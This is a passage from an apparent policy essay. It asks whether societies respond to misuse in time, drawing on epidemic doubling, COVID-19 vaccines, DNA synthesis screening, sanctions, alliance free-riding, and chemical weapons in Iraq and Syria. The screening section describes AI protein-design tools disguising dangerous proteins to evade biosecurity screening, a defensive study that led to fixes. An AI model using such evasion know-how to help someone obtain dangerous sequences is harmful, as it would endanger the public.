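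Zuckerberg expects his claim to become "definitively true" once superintelligence lets people verify that most of the world's code is secure. Even then, owners would have to replace their existing code. IT-Administrator reports that about 1.6 million services were still running a 2019 version of PHP in late October 2026.

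## Evidence from epidemics: whether the response comes in time

A website owner who installs a security fix two weeks late risks an attack in the meantime but often comes to no harm, whereas a health service that acts two weeks late against a disease whose cases double every three days faces about 25 times as many cases. Epidemics are therefore a hard test of the premise that the response comes before the harm becomes unacceptable or irreversible.

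### How delay multiplies harm

An outbreak that starts with N₀ infections and doubles every d days reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) infections after t days. If d is three, a 30-day delay allows ten doublings, which multiply the infections by 1,024. A response that stops the growth nine days sooner prevents three doublings, so the total is one-eighth as large.

Most crimes don't grow like this. If a burglar robs one house a night and the police take nine extra days to catch him, he robs nine more houses, and then the robberies end. But arresting the person who released a disease doesn't slow its spread.

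Computer worms spread by copying themselves, but the response to them can be copied too. One company can write a patch that millions of people download, whereas a factory has to make a separate dose of vaccine for each person. People can also restore their files from backups after a worm, but deaths from an epidemic can't be reversed.

COVID-19 spread about as fast as the disease in this example. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days until governments restricted contact, and that the restrictions typically took nine days to show any effect. Much of this lag came from the way countries counted cases. Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital treatment, so an infection entered the figures only after the patient had fallen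 ill, got worse and received a test result. After the government first asked people with symptoms to isolate, on 13 March 2020, cases kept growing exponentially for nine days. The daily number rose about eightfold in that time, and officials could not tell from the figures whether the policy was working.

Greater capacity gains little time against this kind of growth. Pellis and colleagues point out that doubling a country's hospital capacity would take immense effort and delay running out of beds by only three days. If the work of tracing and isolating cases grows in proportion to the number of infections, a government with 1,000 times as many tracers as its neighbour can start up to about 30 days later and do at least as well.

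The response to SARS, a relative of COVID-19, is probably the best example of counter-action working against an epidemic. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed almost 800, but health workers ended the outbreak within months without a vaccine. They found patients and isolated them, which worked largely because, luckily, people with SARS mostly became infectious after they fell ill. Pellis and colleagues use two imaginary diseases to show how this timing makes some diseases much easier to stop than others. If each patient infects four others, but mostly after symptoms appear, a country has to prevent 75% of transmission, and it can easily do so by having sick people stay at home. If each patient infects only two others, but mostly before symptoms appear, the country has to prevent only 50%, but it may have to quarantine people who feel well.

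The doubling calculation can also exaggerate the harm done by delay, because people change their behaviour when they hear that others are dying. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late" and concludes that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have started a week earlier. It cites modelling in which the earlier start would have reduced deaths in England by 1 July by about 23,000, or 48%. If infections had doubled every three days throughout that week, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 80% of them. The modelled reduction is smaller at least partly because the model allowed for voluntary precautions people were already taking.

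In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a letter to the statistics regulator, the inquiry's secretary later admitted that its executive summary had made the 23,000 figure sound too certain by saying that modelling had "established" it. He preferred the full report's wording that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He also noted that the inquiry's finding about timing rested on all of its evidence, not on one model.

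### What the response to COVID-19 achieved

COVID-19 is the largest recent test of a worldwide response. Nearly every government wanted to stop the virus, and many of the world's best scientists dropped other work to help. There is no good evidence that anyone spread it on purpose, so the pandemic did not test defence against a deliberate attack.

| Date | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
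| 11 January 2020 | 0 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 16 March 2020 | 65 | The first volunteer receives a trial dose of Moderna's vaccine |
| 2 December 2020 | 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 8 December 2020 | 332 | Britain begins vaccinating the public |
| 8 December 2021 | 697 | 45.5% of the world's population has had two doses |

Before COVID-19, the fastest development of a vaccine took about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Almost all of the remaining time went on testing, manufacturing and distribution. An AI that designed vaccines faster would save little time unless it also sped up these later steps. Software flaws involve a similar delay, because writing a patch is often quicker than getting people to install it.

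By the time most people could get a vaccine, COVID-19 had already killed millions. The usual measure is excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) covers 2020 and 2021 and gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The gap reflects both unreported cases and people who died because hospitals couldn't treat their other illnesses. Excess deaths were highest in 2021, at 10.4 million, even though some countries had vaccines throughout the year.

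Vaccines still prevented an estimated 19.8 million of the 31.4 million COVID-19 deaths that would otherwise have occurred in the first year of vaccination. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, made this estimate by fitting a model of the disease to excess deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then running it again without vaccines. When they used officially reported deaths instead, the estimate fell to 14.4 million.

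Watson and colleagues' model assumes that without vaccines, people would have had as much contact with one another as they actually did. Many people would probably have been more careful, and governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, so the true number of lives saved may be lower. HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025) reports that a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University estimated far fewer deaths prevented, about 2.5 million by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, while Watson and colleagues' estimate implies one for every 280. Part of the difference may be that later doses went to people who already had some immunity, but the rest can't be checked directly because no one can observe what would have happened without vaccines.

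Vaccines reached countries unevenly. By December 2021, 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 3.57% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than three in low-income countries. Each dose prevented fewer deaths in low-income countries, but the difference was less than twofold, so most of the 24-fold gap in deaths prevented per person came from how few doses people there received.

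People working together produced a COVID-19 vaccine in record time, but many of those it could have saved never got a dose. The international scheme COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of the population in poorer countries by the end of 2021. It fell short in many of them, and Watson and colleagues blame richer countries that took a larger share of the supply, manufacturers that broke their contracts, and deliveries that arrived unpredictably or close to their expiry dates. Some people also didn't want the vaccine. If every low-income country had reached the 20% target, vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths there. At WHO's target of 40%, they would have prevented more than twice as many as they did.

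### Vaccines within 100 days

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, announced a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies have supported this goal. CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* warns that COVID-19 was far from the worst possible case. It says that SARS and MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses, were roughly 20 and 70 times as lethal as COVID-19, and that only their poor ability to spread prevented a much larger catastrophe.

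Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, used a model to estimate that starting vaccination on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the sequence appeared and 232 days earlier than in reality, would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. Subtracting these from WHO's estimate of 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 leaves more than six million, though the two figures come from different models. CEPI helped pay for the study, and the result favours its own programme, which is a reason for some caution.

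Only 0.26 million of the 8.33 million lives saved would have been in low-income countries. The model starts every country's vaccination campaign earlier but keeps its actual pace. When Barnsley and colleagues also removed shortages and gave every country at least 40% coverage within a year, the total rose to 11.01 million. Most of the gain comes from inventing the vaccine sooner, but a good deal also comes from factories, refrigerators and clinics.

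Even in 100 days, an unchecked epidemic that doubles every three days would double 33 times, enough to turn one infection into more than eight billion. The disease would run out of people to infect before the first vaccine dose was ready. The benefits in the study therefore depend on governments having restricted contact in the meantime. Barnsley and colleagues also considered what would happen if governments used the early vaccine to lift restrictions sooner. In that case, it would have prevented 5.76 million deaths and spared countries a combined 12,600 days of restrictions, or about 70 days for each country in the model.

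Nobody has yet developed a vaccine against a previously unknown disease in 100 days. The most encouraging example is Uganda, where doctors began a vaccine trial four days after the government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025. They could start so quickly because researchers had already developed a candidate vaccine and stored doses in the country. This approach works only for threats that somebody has anticipated, and it fails against some viruses, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine after more than 40 years of research.

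Political support can also disappear. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million in total, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech had produced so quickly. Other governments and companies continued their work, but the technology best suited to the 100-day goal lost a large funder.

### Keeping dangerous DNA from attackers

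A deliberate release could be harder to stop than COVID-19, because an attacker might choose a more dangerous disease or start it in several places. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) is about preparing for a future in which thousands of people can release new pandemics. A vaccine will probably come months after the first infections, so people need other defences that work earlier.

The earliest chance to stop an attacker is before he obtains the pathogen. Many of the largest companies that make DNA to order for researchers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. They have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within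 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

AI protein-design programs make screening harder because they can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several screening organisations tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used publicly available AI programs to create more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. The screening programs did not detect the altered versions reliably.

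The researchers told the makers of the screening software before publishing, as people do when they find a flaw in a computer program, and helped develop fixes. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The response succeeded partly because a small number of suppliers could install the update for all their customers, much as hosting companies did with PHP. The study was entirely computational, so it doesn't establish how many of the altered proteins would have been dangerous.

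Missing 3% may be tolerable if suppliers call the police when they refuse an order, but it is less reassuring if the buyer can quietly try another supplier. Screening also does nothing about companies that don't screen, machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, or germs taken from nature.

### Detecting a release early

If an attacker releases a disease, the next task is to notice it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has monitored wastewater since 2020 and built a network of more than 1,000 sites. It also tests volunteers arriving at some American airports, as well as wastewater from aircraft. Infected people can shed a virus before they see a doctor, so these programmes can detect an outbreak before hospitals fill.

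Most routine wastewater tests look for specific known viruses, so they could miss a new disease. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample, but it costs more, and far fewer sites use it. Scientists also have to pick out a few fragments of an unfamiliar virus from a huge amount of harmless material.

If monitoring in a city of a million people detects a disease once one person in 1,000 has caught it, 1,000 people will already have been infected. Reaching that number takes about 30 days from the first case if infections double every three days. Making the monitoring twice as sensitive would give three more days of warning, which would halve the number of people infected when the response begins, but only if somebody acts on the warning. In early 2020 the British government already had clear signs that the coronavirus was spreading, but the UK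 Covid-19 Inquiry found that its response lacked urgency.

Wastewater monitoring misses places without sewers and diseases that leave too little trace in sewage. A slow disease with no early symptoms could also spread widely before anyone realised it was dangerous. HIV had been infecting people for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

### Masks and cleaner air

Unlike vaccines, masks and air filters can work against a disease that nobody has identified. A well-fitting respirator filters out nearly all airborne particles, whatever germs they carry.

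In early 2020, however, America's national stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million N95 respirators, or about two for each American, and the government then gave away 400 million of them. Two disposable respirators each would not last a family through a month of shopping and work. Reusable ones last much longer, and a country could buy them for all its essential workers before an attack. But respirators protect only people who are wearing them, so they would not help those who catch the disease before anyone raises the alarm.

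If a building already has good ventilation, filters or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, they protect people from the first day of an outbreak, even before anyone has raised an alarm. ASHRAE, a professional society for building engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is binding only where a government or building owner adopts it. Far-UVC lamps use a wavelength that seems much safer for skin and eyes than that of older germicidal lamps, but they are still uncommon.

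Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold. If the air were clean everywhere, that reduction would be enough on its own to end an outbreak in which each person infects three others. If only the places where half of all infections happen had the equipment, each person would still infect about 1.9 others, and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly. People spend much of their time at home, where no employer or government is going to install the equipment, and air cleaning does little about germs that spread by touch, food or water. Even partial coverage would give the other defences more time, and the money would not be wasted if no attack ever came, because cleaner air also prevents ordinary colds and flu.

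### Mirror bacteria

Some biological threats could defeat most of these measures. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same form for their proteins and the same form for their DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have the opposite form of each.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), an article in Science, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. Immune systems depend largely on recognising the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. It could infect people, animals and plants, and would escape many of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists thought making one was probably at least ten years away and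 would require major advances.

Masks and filters would still catch mirror bacteria, because they work on particles of any kind. But they wouldn't protect crops in fields or wild animals, and a bacterium that established itself in soil and water might be impossible to remove. If the warning is right, mirror bacteria could be one of Bostrom's black balls, and stopping the person responsible wouldn't help once the organism had escaped.

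The warning is also a hopeful example of people acting early. Some of the scientists who signed it had worked towards mirror life, and they spoke out when all they had lost was a line of research. Only a few well-equipped laboratories could make progress at this stage, so persuading scientists and their funders may be enough. It would no longer be enough if the work became cheap and easy.

### Waiting for a first harmful example

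In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg proposes adjusting to biological and chemical risks if harmful examples begin to emerge. He calls for "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents. He writes that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades, but that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. In the meantime, he wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and regulators to approve new treatments faster.

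These proposals are sensible. The repair of the screening software supports his view that physical materials are easier to control than knowledge. Faster approval would shorten one of the slow steps in the COVID-19 response, though regulators would still need enough evidence that vaccines are safe, because they are given to healthy people. The plan to change strategy after the first harmful examples is the weak part, because it assumes that the world could withstand them.

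Society can sometimes respond to an attack before the damage grows much larger. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Within weeks, the American government required tamper-resistant packaging for such medicines. The packaging has protected customers ever since, even though no court has ever convicted anyone of the murders. The attack was terrible for the victims and their families, but it was small compared with what copycats could have done.

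South Korea also learned from a small epidemic. A MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It authorised its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, before the country had a large outbreak.

Governments can be slow to learn even from a disaster as large as the first wave of COVID-19. In the autumn of 2020, the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast again acted too late, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Scotland did better with quick local restrictions. All four governments then failed to prepare for the faster-spreading Alpha variant, which the inquiry considers entirely foreseeable. They had learned to delay reopening by the time the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, a year after the first lockdown. The UK could correct its mistakes because COVID-19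 killed a small minority of those it infected and left the government, hospitals and food supply working. In an outbreak of a much deadlier disease, governments might not be able to correct theirs.

Whether waiting is reasonable depends on how likely the first attack is to be small. As an illustration, nine in ten biological attacks might kill about ten people, and one in ten might kill ten million. If society always learned enough from a small attack to prevent a large one, waiting would work 90% of the time, but the first attack would still kill about a million people on average. Zuckerberg could rightly point out that these numbers are invented and that precautions also do harm, such as delaying medical discoveries. But a policy of waiting needs some estimate of the odds, and he admits that history is little help in making one.

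The quiet record so far is inconclusive, because past experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. The record also comes almost entirely from a time when would-be attackers had no capable AI to help them.

People can learn the right lesson from a harmful example only if they recognise it. Doctors may take weeks to realise that an outbreak is unusual, and investigators may never find out whether it was deliberate or whether an AI model played any part. The Meta essay also promises a "fully private mode" for personal AI agents, in which even the company can't see what people do. This privacy is valuable to law-abiding users, but it also means that Meta could not see someone preparing an attack, so the first sign might be sick people arriving in hospital.

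Society also has to change its strategy in time. If the first attacker used an open-weight model, the developer can't recall it, and a second attacker can use a copy while governments are still investigating the first attack.

Defenders can get examples of misuse without anyone being harmed. A company can test what its model would tell an attacker, and police can examine failed plots. Researchers who tested DNA screening produced thousands of such examples on a computer and started fixing the screening software before they published.

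## Whether others act together against a harmful state

Nearly every government wanted COVID-19 to end, and hardly anyone wants their website hacked. But when a state is causing the harm, other governments may trade with it, fear it or hope that it wins. Even those that want to stop it would usually prefer that others bear the burden.

### Leaving the cost to others

Suppose stopping an aggressor is worth 6 to each of two neighbouring countries and costs 10 in total. If they split the cost equally, each gains 1. If only one acts, it loses 4 while the other gains 6. Each country does better by staying out, whatever the other does, so neither opposes the aggressor. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

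The University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances* uses this game to explain free-riding and notes an exception. A country whose own benefit exceeds the whole cost will act alone if it has to. With a benefit of 12 instead of 6, it would gain 2 by acting alone. But it would still prefer its neighbour to act first, and the aggressor gains time while both wait.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that free-riding is worst in large groups. When millions of people share a benefit and each gets a tiny part of it, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it voluntarily, which is why governments collect taxes. No world government exists to tax countries for their common protection. However, there are only about 200 countries, and a few are so large that they gain a lot from their own efforts.

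Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, illustrated what happens in a small group like this with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for each unit of defence. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's 10 units protect both countries. Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none, and the alliance has 10 units instead of 14.

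The two countries also end up with less defence than they would choose together. If an eleventh unit costs 10 and is worth 8 to Big Atlantis and 4 to Little Atlantis, they would gain 2 by buying it jointly, but neither will buy it alone. In a more realistic version of the model, Little Atlantis buys some defence, though less than its share.

NATO in 1964 roughly fitted the model. According to figures in Olson and Zeckhauser's paper, the United States produced about 60% of the alliance's output and paid for about 71% of its defence. It spent 9.0% of its output on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest member in the data, spent 1.7%. Portugal, the clearest exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent at the second-highest rate, at least partly because it was fighting wars in its African colonies.

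The Cato Institute (2023) calculates that since about 1960 the United States has, on average, produced 36% of the combined economic output of itself and its allies but paid for more than 61% of their combined defence spending. Cato thinks this is partly because allies free-ride and partly because American governments wanted control over their alliances and accepted an unequal share of the cost to keep it.

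Countries free-ride less when they fear for their survival. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even though American mobilisation was giving it more and more protection that it did not have to provide itself. Olson and Zeckhauser expected allies to share costs more evenly in such emergencies. An aggressor that threatens several strong countries at once can therefore expect a much fuller response than one that picks a victim few others depend on.

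### Disagreement over who is doing harm

Besides free-riding on others' efforts to stop an aggressor, governments often disagree about who the aggressor is. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, inspectors never found the stockpiles, and the UN Secretary-General later called the invasion illegal. The coalition's leaders saw it as the rest of the world acting against a harmful state. Many others thought the coalition was the harmful actor, but no third country used force to stop it.

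AI could cause the same kind of dispute. If a government trains a very powerful model and says it is for defence, its allies may feel safer while its rivals prepare for an attack.

The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions and can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto these decisions. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. Five days later, 141 countries voted in the General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw, but the demand wasn't binding. Many governments still sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions. Countries can therefore respond despite a veto, but the response is smaller because governments that would rather stay out have no legal duty to join in. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AI, both have a veto.

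### How often coalitions stop a rising power

Scholars of international relations say that states "balance" when they arm themselves or join forces against a state that threatens to dominate them. If balancing were reliable, it would be good evidence for the counter-action argument, because each state would only have to look after itself, without needing friendship or a world government.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of this question that range from ancient to modern times. According to a summary by Oxford University Press (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common across more than forty systems of states and 7,500 years. Europe, which inspired much of balance-of-power theory, was exceptional because no single power came to dominate it.

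Alliances against an aggressive state can fail, as they did in ancient China. The kingdom of Qin had six large rivals, which together were stronger and repeatedly allied against it. But each rival could hope that Qin would attack somebody else next, and Qin broke up their alliances with bribes, threats and separate deals. It conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

Balancing may also depend on what kind of power is rising. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the past five centuries, European states often formed coalitions against a dominant land power but did so much less often against the leading sea power. As naval strength became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while land powers want their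 neighbours' territory.

Other countries might see a leader in AI as more like a sea power than a land power. The leader would have something valuable to sell, and its customers would lose by opposing it. The comparison is speculative, but it suggests other countries might not resist the leader until they already depended on its technology.

In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon draws on his review of four books about the subject. He concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though a weaker version might hold. States worry about one another's power, but this doesn't reliably produce a balance.

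The success rate of about half also refers to preventing domination, not preventing harm. Europe counts as a success for balancing because a coalition defeated Nazi Germany, but tens of millions of people died first. The case supports the weaker claim that coalitions prevent domination, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that they prevent harm.

### How often sanctions work

Governments often use sanctions when they want to do more than complain but less than fight. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. Some had several targets or phases, so there were 204 cases in total. They scored each case on how far the countries imposing sanctions got what they wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, both on a scale of 1 to 4. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

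| What the sanctions were meant to achieve | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| A change of government, or democracy | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker military | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| All cases | 204 | 34% |

The table counts a score of 9 as a success, though it means that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the countries imposing them only partly reached. Sanctions helped in only four of the 19 cases involving military adventures. This is the worst result for the counter-action argument, because an attack on a neighbour is the clearest case of a state harming others.

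Hufbauer and colleagues found no overall difference in international cooperation between sanctions that succeeded and those that failed. When the goal was a major one, such as weakening a country's military or making it give up territory, cooperation was greater in the successful cases. But a coalition takes time to assemble, and its members may agree only on weak measures. The near-universal sanctions against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 were a rare exception. Iraq lost roughly half of its pre-war output, yet its forces stayed in Kuwait until an American-led army drove them out.

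A coalition's sanctions are less likely to succeed when a powerful ally helps the target. The target had outside help in 11% of the successful cases and 23% of the failures, which works out to a success rate of about 20% with such help and about 38% without it. Sanctions also succeeded less often against targets that were already hostile to the countries imposing them (19%) than against friendly ones (46%), which makes them a weaker safeguard when the harmful state is an enemy.

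Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, thought even these results were far too generous. An earlier edition of the data counted 40 successes in 115 cases, but he accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. Of the other 35, he judged that 18 had been settled by direct or indirect force, eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concession, six weren't economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

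Pape's explanation is that modern states are good at enduring hardship. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, officials find substitutes for missing goods, and an unpopular government can shift the hardship onto its opponents. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended their study in the same journal the following year, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape counts only cases where sanctions achieved the goal on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues also count cases where sanctions helped.

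The counter-action argument is that others will stop a harmful actor somehow, not necessarily through sanctions alone. A case in which sanctions failed but an army succeeded may therefore still support it, so Pape's recount damages the argument less than it seems to. The data are also an imperfect test. They include sanctions that powerful countries imposed on governments they simply disliked, such as American pressure on Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile. They also leave out any government that never attacked because it expected to suffer for it.

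Even when sanctions work, they can be slow, and a war may be over before they succeed. The successful cases lasted 4.4 years on average, and the four that helped to end military adventures lasted 1.3 years.

### Iraq's chemical weapons

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Iraq had joined, forbade the use of poison gas in war. UN specialists examined victims in Iran in March 1984 and confirmed that they had been exposed to mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq until 1986.

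Few powerful governments wanted Iran to win its war with Iraq. The United States gave Iraq intelligence about Iranian forces, the Soviet Union sold it weapons, and Western companies sold it ingredients and equipment for making chemical weapons. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. No country imposed a serious penalty on Iraq. A number of governments had taken a useful step in 1985 by forming the Australia Group to control exports of ingredients for chemical weapons.

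Two and a half years after the chemical attack on Halabja, Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, and dozens of countries joined the response. They had much more at stake this time, including much of the world's oil, and no permanent member of the Security Council was willing to protect him. After the war, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of large stocks. This disarmament was a response to the invasion, and it came about eight years after Iraq's large-scale chemical attacks began.

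### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 the Syrian army attacked suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin, killing more than 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's most important ally, worked out a deal with the Americans to prevent them. Syria agreed under pressure from both countries, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Security Council then voted unanimously to require Syria to declare its chemical weapons and give them up (Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025).

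This was an achievement, because a dictator in the middle of a civil war let foreigners remove a stockpile he had spent years building. The OPCW (2026), the international organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, reports that all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 have since been destroyed.

But the attacks continued. In April 2014, before the removal was complete, a chlorine attack took place in the town of Talmenes, and UN and OPCW investigators later blamed government forces. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so Syria could legally keep it as long as nobody used it as a weapon. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators also blamed the government for this attack, and Russia used its veto to end their mandate. The United States punished the Syrian government with missile strikes in 2017, and again with Britain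 and France in 2018, but the government stayed in power.

Inspectors had also been relying on a false declaration. In 2026, 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about the declaration were still unresolved. Syria had declared 26 sites, and Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that there may be more than 100 others. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he doubted anyone could ever produce a completely accurate list (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

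### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, so the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has joined, banned its production from 2010. Some manufacturers broke the ban because they wanted cheap foam. They harmed others for profit, but this is misuse only in a loose sense because they had no particular wish to hurt anybody.

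Scientists detected them by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. Two networks monitor it at 13 remote sites around the world, and researchers can estimate how much people are still releasing because they know roughly how fast it breaks down. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the networks, explains that the concentration should have fallen faster after the ban, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly.

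Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They combined wind records with readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which sometimes receive polluted air from the mainland.

| CFC-11 emissions, in thousands of tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Mid-2010s | 2019 |
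|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Scientists announced the global increase in CFC-11 emissions in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had returned to their earlier level. According to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, the Chinese government had cracked down on illegal production. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) are more tentative about the cause in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*. They write that the world seems to have avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, "perhaps" because of timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government.

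NOAA estimates that the illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak it for years and cause further damage. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody knows which regions account for the rest, because the monitoring networks have gaps.

### Why the responses differed

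Other governments knew or strongly suspected who was responsible in each of these cases, so the interests of powerful governments explain the results much better than knowledge does. Most of them preferred Iraq to Iran. Russia helped its ally in 2013 by making him give up weapons, and in 2017 by getting rid of the investigators. China's government had little reason to defend a few foam makers, who had legal substitutes for CFC-11 and were breaking Chinese law.

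CFC-11 was also easier to monitor than Syria's chemical weapons. The gas drifted abroad, where scientists could measure it without China's permission, while inspectors in Syria depended on access and information that Assad controlled. CFC-11 also did its harm slowly enough that the ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal emissions, whereas the people of Halabja needed help sooner than the Security Council could agree to act.

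The success with CFC-11 was against companies, not a state. It is encouraging for cases where a criminal group uses AI in a country whose government is willing to stop the group. It is much weaker evidence about a government that uses AI for its own attacks, because that government would be ordering the attacks it is best placed to stop.

### How deterrence works and how it breaks

Deterrence requires attribution, which means establishing who was behind an attack with enough confidence to act on it. It also requires a threat that others would carry out and an attacker who cares about the consequences.

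The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished. If there is an 80% chance that others identify the attacker, and a 50% chance that they then punish it, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. That is four times the gain, so a government that weighs the two will hold back. It must also expect to go unpunished if it holds back, because otherwise it gains nothing by restraint.

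**Anonymity** would make the same attack worthwhile. If the chance of attribution drops from 80% to 10%, the expected punishment falls from 40 to 5. The origin of a missile is usually clear, but the origin of a computer attack or a disease often isn't. Investigators took almost seven years to name their main suspect in the American anthrax letters of 2001. Attackers can also frame somebody else. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues in their software that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

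Evidence of who carried out an attack also has to convince other governments. The false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 made this harder. In August 2013, the British parliament voted against joining air strikes on Syria after a debate in which many members mentioned Iraq. Widely available AI could also weaken the evidence itself. If an attacker used an open-weight model that millions of people had downloaded, identifying the model would reveal little about who the attacker was.

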